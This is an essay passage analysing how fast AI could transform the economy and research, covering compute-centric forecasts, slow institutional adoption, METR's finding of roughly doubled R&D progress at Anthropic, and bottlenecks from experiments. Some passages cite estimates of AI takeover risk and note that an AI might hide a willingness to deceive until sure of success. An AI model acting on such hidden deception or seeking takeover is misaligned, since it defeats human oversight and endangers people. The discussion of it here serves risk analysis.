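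Davidson measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used to train an AI with the quality of the algorithms. He estimates how much more effective compute AI needs for the last tasks than for the first 20 percent, and how fast effective compute will grow as companies spend more and chips and algorithms improve. Growth speeds up as AI takes over tasks in AI research and chip design. For example, if the gap were 10,000-fold and effective compute grew tenfold a year, crossing the gap would take four years, or two if AI's help raised growth to a hundredfold a year.

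The table gives his estimates from *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which assume that AI reaches 100 percent before 2100. The last column covers only AI research tasks.

| Time from 20 to 100 percent | All thinking work | AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | No estimate |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

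Davidson expects the whole economy to change faster because AI would automate AI research first. By the time AI could do a fifth of all thinking work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research, and progress would be speeding up.

These are the most useful numbers in the debate, but they are poor evidence that progress will be smooth, because the model assumes that each increase in effective compute lets AI do somewhat more tasks. If Yudkowsky is right that one change in design can open up hundreds of tasks at once, the model leaves out the jumps that would make progress sudden. The model also covers only what AI could do, not what people use it for, so the economy might still employ many office workers after AI became able to do every office job.

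### Slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor, who warned that AI might slow science down, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people will take decades to adopt AI widely. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a normal technology can be important. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it can also be unpredictable. They reject the idea of AI as something like a new species that acts on its own.

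Electricity is their best precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory around the flow of work. This required new buildings and managers who thought differently.

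If AI took as long to spread as electric motors did in factories, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it would be doing half of what it could usefully do by about 2060. AI will probably get there sooner, because factories had to buy motors and wait for power lines, while most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. AI can also help to redesign the work. But a hospital that wants to let an AI prescribe drugs still has to change its rules, its insurance and its staff's habits, and a more capable AI would not speed up those changes.

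In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) seek a position between those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from AI. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They also treat obstacles such as slow clinical trials as problems to work on, starting by finding out what prevents faster trials.

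They cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of the first camp, which they say often ignores obstacles. This seems unfair, because his essay discusses cells, trials and regulators at length, and his doubts about the first year come from the same delays they want people to study. They do disagree with him about how well intelligence can get around those delays.

Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect daily life to change gradually, but a much weaker reason to expect AI's abilities to grow slowly, because an AI company can use its own AI in its research without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of the tasks in most office jobs "won't be a phase change", because people will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. But he thinks the balance could break if AI builds its successors with no people involved, and he suggests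 that governments regulate this.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they expected similar things until shortly before the takeoff. The one question they found was whether an AI would reach a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance below 8 percent. Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano said that losing the bet might raise his estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent.

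Christiano lost the bet in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI said it had used general-purpose techniques rather than a model built for the competition. The bet is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky, though. Both AIs solved five of the six problems but failed on the last and hardest, and Christiano had said in advance that he would change his mind less if that happened. He had also pointed out that few people had invested in AI for proving theorems. By his argument, progress should be smooth mainly where many companies are already spending heavily.

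AI went from small improvements on known results in 2025 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Whether that was a jump depends on the measure, as it did for ships. The proof came nine years earlier than the latest forecast, slightly too few for AI Impacts to record a jump, but it was far enough ahead of July's forecast to count as one. The proof was worth centuries of progress when measured by the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line, but that share is a single feature of the problem, and AI Impacts found most of its jumps in measures of single features.

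Weaker versions of AI also came first, as Christiano expected. AI won Olympiad gold, then disproved a famous conjecture, then proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and each result astonished mathematicians. The gaps between these results shrank from almost a year to a few weeks, so mathematicians had very little time to adjust.

Programming has been more gradual. In 2021 Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually, with no sudden leap in value, while Yudkowsky said that neither stagnation nor a leap would surprise him. Five years later, Narayanan writes, AI writes nearly all the code at many companies. Yet these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether the software is much better. People had feared that AI would make software engineers obsolete and flood the world with new programs. These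 limited effects are good evidence that AI will change daily life slowly, because the software industry has few regulations and eager users.

AI's performance has also varied widely between tasks. Kapoor and colleagues report a "growing chasm" between how well it does on work with checkable answers and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This uneven progress fits Davidson's picture, in which AI masters one task after another, better than it fits a single advance that lets AI do everything. Progress could still end in a sudden jump if the remaining tasks all depend on one missing ability, such as judging which questions are worth asking.

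World output figures so far fit Yudkowsky's view better. AI can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, yet the world economy is still growing far more slowly than 19 percent a year. Christiano expected AI this capable to come with much larger economic effects. He was right that companies would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI by this stage, but they are spending most of that money in the hope of future profits.

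### Gradual can still be fast and dangerous

Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) presents a gradual takeoff as reassuring. Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started and that people would get used to each wonder as it came. He described exponential progress as one smooth curve, though it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

This is a fair description of how such growth feels. If AI's abilities doubled every year, people would always expect to gain as much in the next year as in all of history, and the past would look slow. But a smooth curve can be very steep. In the same essay, Altman raised the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a month. That would be 120 years of progress per year, faster than the century in one year that Amodei considers very unlikely.

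A change can be gradual and still be very fast. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Everest, which is gradual in that no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but is still very steep. Davidson's central estimate is that it will take three years to go from AI that can do a fifth of human work to AI that can do all of it, and less than another year to reach AI significantly better than people.

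Altman sounded less reassuring by December 2026. He told the a16z podcast that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". According to Sanders, Altman was not very confident that nothing would go wrong if companies started full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. He called for limits on how fast and how far it may go.

Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, has become even more worried. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and in November 2026 he gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He puts the risk over three years at nearly 50 percent if AI companies take no steps to prevent it (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).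 He also sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

These figures do not contradict his earlier view, since he had always given a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. But they are hard to reconcile with his prediction about world output. Three years of growth at about 3 percent have raised output by 9 percent since November 2023, so it would have to grow by another 83 percent in a single year to double by November 2027. If such an AI does arrive by then, the takeoff could still count as slow by his definition, but only if the economy took several years to respond, in which case world output would be useless as a warning.

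Others put the odds lower. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between the economist Ege Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. They agree that the difference is not large and that either figure is high enough to require a plan.

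The main safety advantage of a gradual takeoff is that people can learn from the failures of weaker AI before they have to rely on stronger AI. That works only if each stage lasts longer than it takes to find and fix what went wrong. If companies release a new generation of AI every six months and a serious flaw takes a year to understand, two more generations will have arrived before anyone knows how to fix it. Some flaws might not show in the weaker versions, such as a willingness to deceive that an AI acts on only when it is sure of success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's proposal that companies gain time by pausing work on better algorithms for their most advanced AI until their security and their methods of controlling it have caught up.

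## Could AI that improves AI make the change sudden after all?

Experiments are much faster in AI research than in biology. A researcher with an idea for a better model can write the code, train a small version and look at the results within hours or days, without waiting for cells to divide or patients to enrol. Slow experiments make Amodei doubt that a century of biology could fit into one year, but waiting for results would hold back AI research much less.

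Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports how quickly Claude has improved at one task in AI development. In the same test, every new model gets code that trains a small AI and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The Claude models made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

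In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Building and testing a full-size model takes months, so AI research also has a slow final test, though it is much shorter than a clinical trial.

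### When does the loop speed up?

Developers improve AI by using more computing power and by writing better software, which here includes the design of a model and the way it learns. Software efficiency doubles when the same ability takes half as much computing power. Better software lets the same chips run more AI systems that do research, or more capable ones, which can then improve the software again.

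This loop speeds up only if the gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the research input. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, but takes longer if r is below 1, so progress slows even though AI is improving itself.

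In the earlier equation for research, r is λ/β. The table assumes that λ is 3/4 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 38 days | 2 years 7 months |
| 3 | 8 days | 1 year 8 months |

Even a loop that meets the condition can take years to produce a thousandfold gain. The later doublings in the bottom row would also each take less time than training a new full-size model takes today, so they would have to come from much shorter training runs or from changes that need no retraining, such as faster code for running a model.

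Nobody knows r with any precision. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that software efficiency and research input have each tripled every year, which puts r at 1, on the borderline. But they list estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because the estimates cover different parts of the training process. If research input tripled every year, r would be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

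In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) tried to forecast what would happen once AI could do all AI research. They guessed that software progress would at first become 2 to 32 times faster, that r would then be between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software would eventually reach a limit. On those guesses, there is about a 60 percent chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

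Davidson and Houlden count a year of progress as what AI developers have recently achieved in a year with better software and more computing together. Ten such years is a very large change. Ten years before these forecasts of late 2026, the best language models could not write a coherent page. Davidson and Houlden think that much progress in a single year is unlikely. They consider several times the recent pace more probable, which is well short of a transformation within days.

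### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

People still do some of the research, so doubling software efficiency does not yet double research input. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far the loop is from speeding up without extra people or chips. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With r at 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research input, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point.

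Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research input by about 48 percent, less than half of what the loop requires. They expect the gain per point to rise, because recent models help researchers more than earlier ones did.

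The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's computing to zero, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt" and think one is very likely, probably in parts of the work where it is easy to check whether a change has helped.

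### Is there enough computing power?

An AI that could do everything a human researcher does would still need computers to test its ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily thinking can replace that computing, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. They used data on staff numbers, pay and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is below 1, computing limits how fast research can go, and an intelligence explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

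The paper gives two opposite answers. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies used far more of it per employee. If all computing is equally useful for research, this implies an elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing of 2.58, which means one can easily replace the other.

But the largest models also grew enormously. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the best current model, each experiment became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests they had no substitute. Assuming experiments must be this big, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless experiments increase too.

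The data are too weak to settle which answer is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume research computing was always a third as large as training computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. That ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. A constant error would not distort the results, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort both. The more optimistic result is also fragile, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way.

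Small experiments offer one way around the bottleneck. If results from models a thousandth of full size held reliably at full size, researchers could test a thousand times as many ideas on the same chips. The project on supervising stronger AI suggests that they may not. Cunningham and colleagues also describe evidence that much past software progress has mainly helped very large models. If so, progress from new ideas would have to wait for bigger computers. However, researchers may have found such ideas because their companies kept building bigger models. With a fixed number of chips, they would have had more reason to look for ideas that help small models.

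Companies can also buy more chips, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth depends on factories, electricity and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its AI.

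METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies'.

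METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, and researchers told METR only of "signs of life" there.

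Outsiders cannot check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of software progress and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Unpublished evidence may therefore exist that could settle the argument about computing power.

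Anthropic's own figures are close to METR's. Its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

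The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. The speed-up may be narrower than it sounds. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, but all three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

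### Ten times faster researchers, twice the progress

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling progress requires researchers to work far more than twice as fast. The argument has three steps.

First, better software is only one source of progress, and the computing power used for training is not growing any faster than before. Suppose software and computing each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing still contributes one, software has to contribute three to raise the total from two to four. Cotra thinks software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

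Second, researchers need computing power for their experiments. If thinking and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, software progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed. To make software progress 2 to 3 times faster, researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times faster.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic had been progressing at the higher speed for months, so its researchers would need more help from AI than at the start just to maintain that speed. Cotra roughly estimates that they now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

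This means each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, including the reading, talking and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speed-up "serial labor acceleration". It would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

The answer depends heavily on METR's figure. The table repeats the first two steps with different values of that figure, assuming that software and computing previously contributed equally and that AI caused the whole speed-up.

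| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 (high end of the interval) | 4.6 | 21 |

If AI caused only 80 percent of the speed-up, the main estimate falls from 7.8 to about 6.

Cotra points out that ten is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report. That is weak support, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the typical answer was four times as much output, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. According to the Redwood Research post, even a fourfold speed-up of this kind is very unlikely. Anthropic's engineers were also merging 8 times as much code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers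 are at least twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

If Cotra is right, her calculation is evidence of a bottleneck as well as an acceleration, because researchers who work ten times as fast are producing only twice the progress. By the same formula, working 100 times as fast would speed up software progress tenfold but overall progress only 5.5-fold. Anthropic has noticed a smaller bottleneck in its own work, where human review now slows things down because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

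Her estimate also suggests that the need for experiments limits progress less than it could. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited thinking could at most double the pace of software progress. If AI really has made software progress almost three times as fast, then thinking must replace experiments more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI must also have made experiments cheaper.

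### Other signs of acceleration

OpenAI is also using AI much more in its research. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing that went to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable to researchers. But to grow that much, the share must have started at 1 percent or less, so part of the rise comes from the low starting point.

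Greater use of AI does not show how much faster the research goes. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who handed half of the work to AI and got it back instantly would be only twice as fast. Cotra's tenfold figure therefore requires AI to do nearly all of the work.

AI can also work alone for longer. METR measures this with a "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon completes, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that the horizon had been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven. It rose from about an hour and a half for a Claude model from early 2025 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in 2028. However, these are largely software tasks, and a company could not rely on an AI that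 fails half the time.

Research also takes judgement, which is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest a next step for each. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. But where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

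### How soon could an explosion come?

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic made about two years of progress in the past year, and its pace doubled. A simple version of the reasoning assumes that every further two years' worth of progress doubles the pace again. At the present pace, the next two years' worth would take one year, the following two six months, and the two after that three months, so the pace would become infinite after two years. Cotra's extrapolation is faster still, but like the simple version, it fails if the supply of computing or good ideas does not keep up. It also relies on a single doubling, which METR's data can only just distinguish from a much smaller change.

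Others have extended different trends and reached similar dates. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance an AI would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028.

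AI's rapid progress in mathematics gives only limited support to such early dates. It is a reasonable guide to the parts of AI research that consist of algorithms and proofs, but unlike mathematics, AI research also requires experiments on thousands of scarce chips.

Erdil is more doubtful than Kokotajlo that an explosion will come before 2029, but the METR study should make the earlier dates seem more likely. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and experienced forecasters whether growth in effective computing (software and hardware combined) would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median forecaster gave it 8 percent. A little over a year later, one leading company seems to be progressing at about twice its former speed. This makes it a serious possibility that AI's abilities will change suddenly, over one or two years. It is weaker evidence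 for a change over days, since people still choose the research directions and full-size models still take months to build.

### What science would still have to wait for

In footnote 10 of his essay, Amodei accepts that powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI, but he expects the other limits on science to reduce the effect.

Whether he is right depends on how well thinking can replace physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a formula that combines the two and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70 percent of research spending in the United States. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of thinking by 1,000, and an intelligence explosion then multiplies it by another 1,000, while the laboratories stay the same size. The table leaves out duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

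| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed after the first 1,000-fold increase | Research speed after the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula) | 126 times normal | 15,800 times normal |
| 0.5 | 3.326 times normal | 3.333 times normal |

If the elasticity is 1, Amodei's footnote is badly wrong and self-improvement matters more than anything else, but if it is 0.5, an intelligence explosion would make almost no difference to the speed of science. AI research seems to lie between these values, if Cotra's estimate is about right. Biology is probably closer to 0.5, since its experiments take longer and are harder to simulate.

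But the formula treats an intelligence explosion only as an increase in the amount of thinking. A far more capable AI might also find ways to learn the same things from fewer or faster experiments.

Greater intelligence could certainly reduce the number of rounds of experiments. Suppose one of 1,024 genes causes a disease, and each experiment can show whether that gene is in a chosen group. Halving the list each time finds the gene in ten experiments, and no researcher, however clever, can guarantee finding it in fewer. If an AI could use old data to narrow the list to four genes, two experiments would be enough. A new instrument that tested every gene at once could find it in one. Greater intelligence can help by making better use of existing knowledge or by inventing the instrument, but it cannot extract an answer that the old data do not contain.

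More precise measurements could also shorten trials. If an AI designed a scan that halved the random variation between patients' results, a trial would need only a quarter as many patients to detect the same benefit. At the same rate of recruitment, enrolment would take four months instead of sixteen, but the patients would still have to take the drug for as long as before.

Together, such savings could make Amodei's doubts about the first year too cautious for some laboratory work. In the earlier illustration, a century of biology needed 20 successive rounds of three months each, or five years. If a far more capable AI needed only ten rounds of five weeks each, they would take just under a year. That is conceivable for work with bacteria or fast-growing cells, if there were enough laboratories to run all the other projects at the same time.

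A sudden change is much harder to imagine in research on effects that take years to appear. Anthropic writes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". An AI could simulate those decades, but for a new kind of drug, doctors could not know whether to trust the simulation until some patients had taken the drug for a long time.

For a slow disease, each attempt at a drug takes two and a half years even in the best case described earlier, so three attempts in a row take seven and a half. An AI that always chose the right drug the first time would save five of those years. Making that AI a thousand times more intelligent would save very little more time. If Cotra's naive extrapolation were correct and such an AI arrived in November 2027, its first drug for a slow disease would reach patients around May 2030, and doctors would not learn the effects of taking it for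 20 years until 2050.
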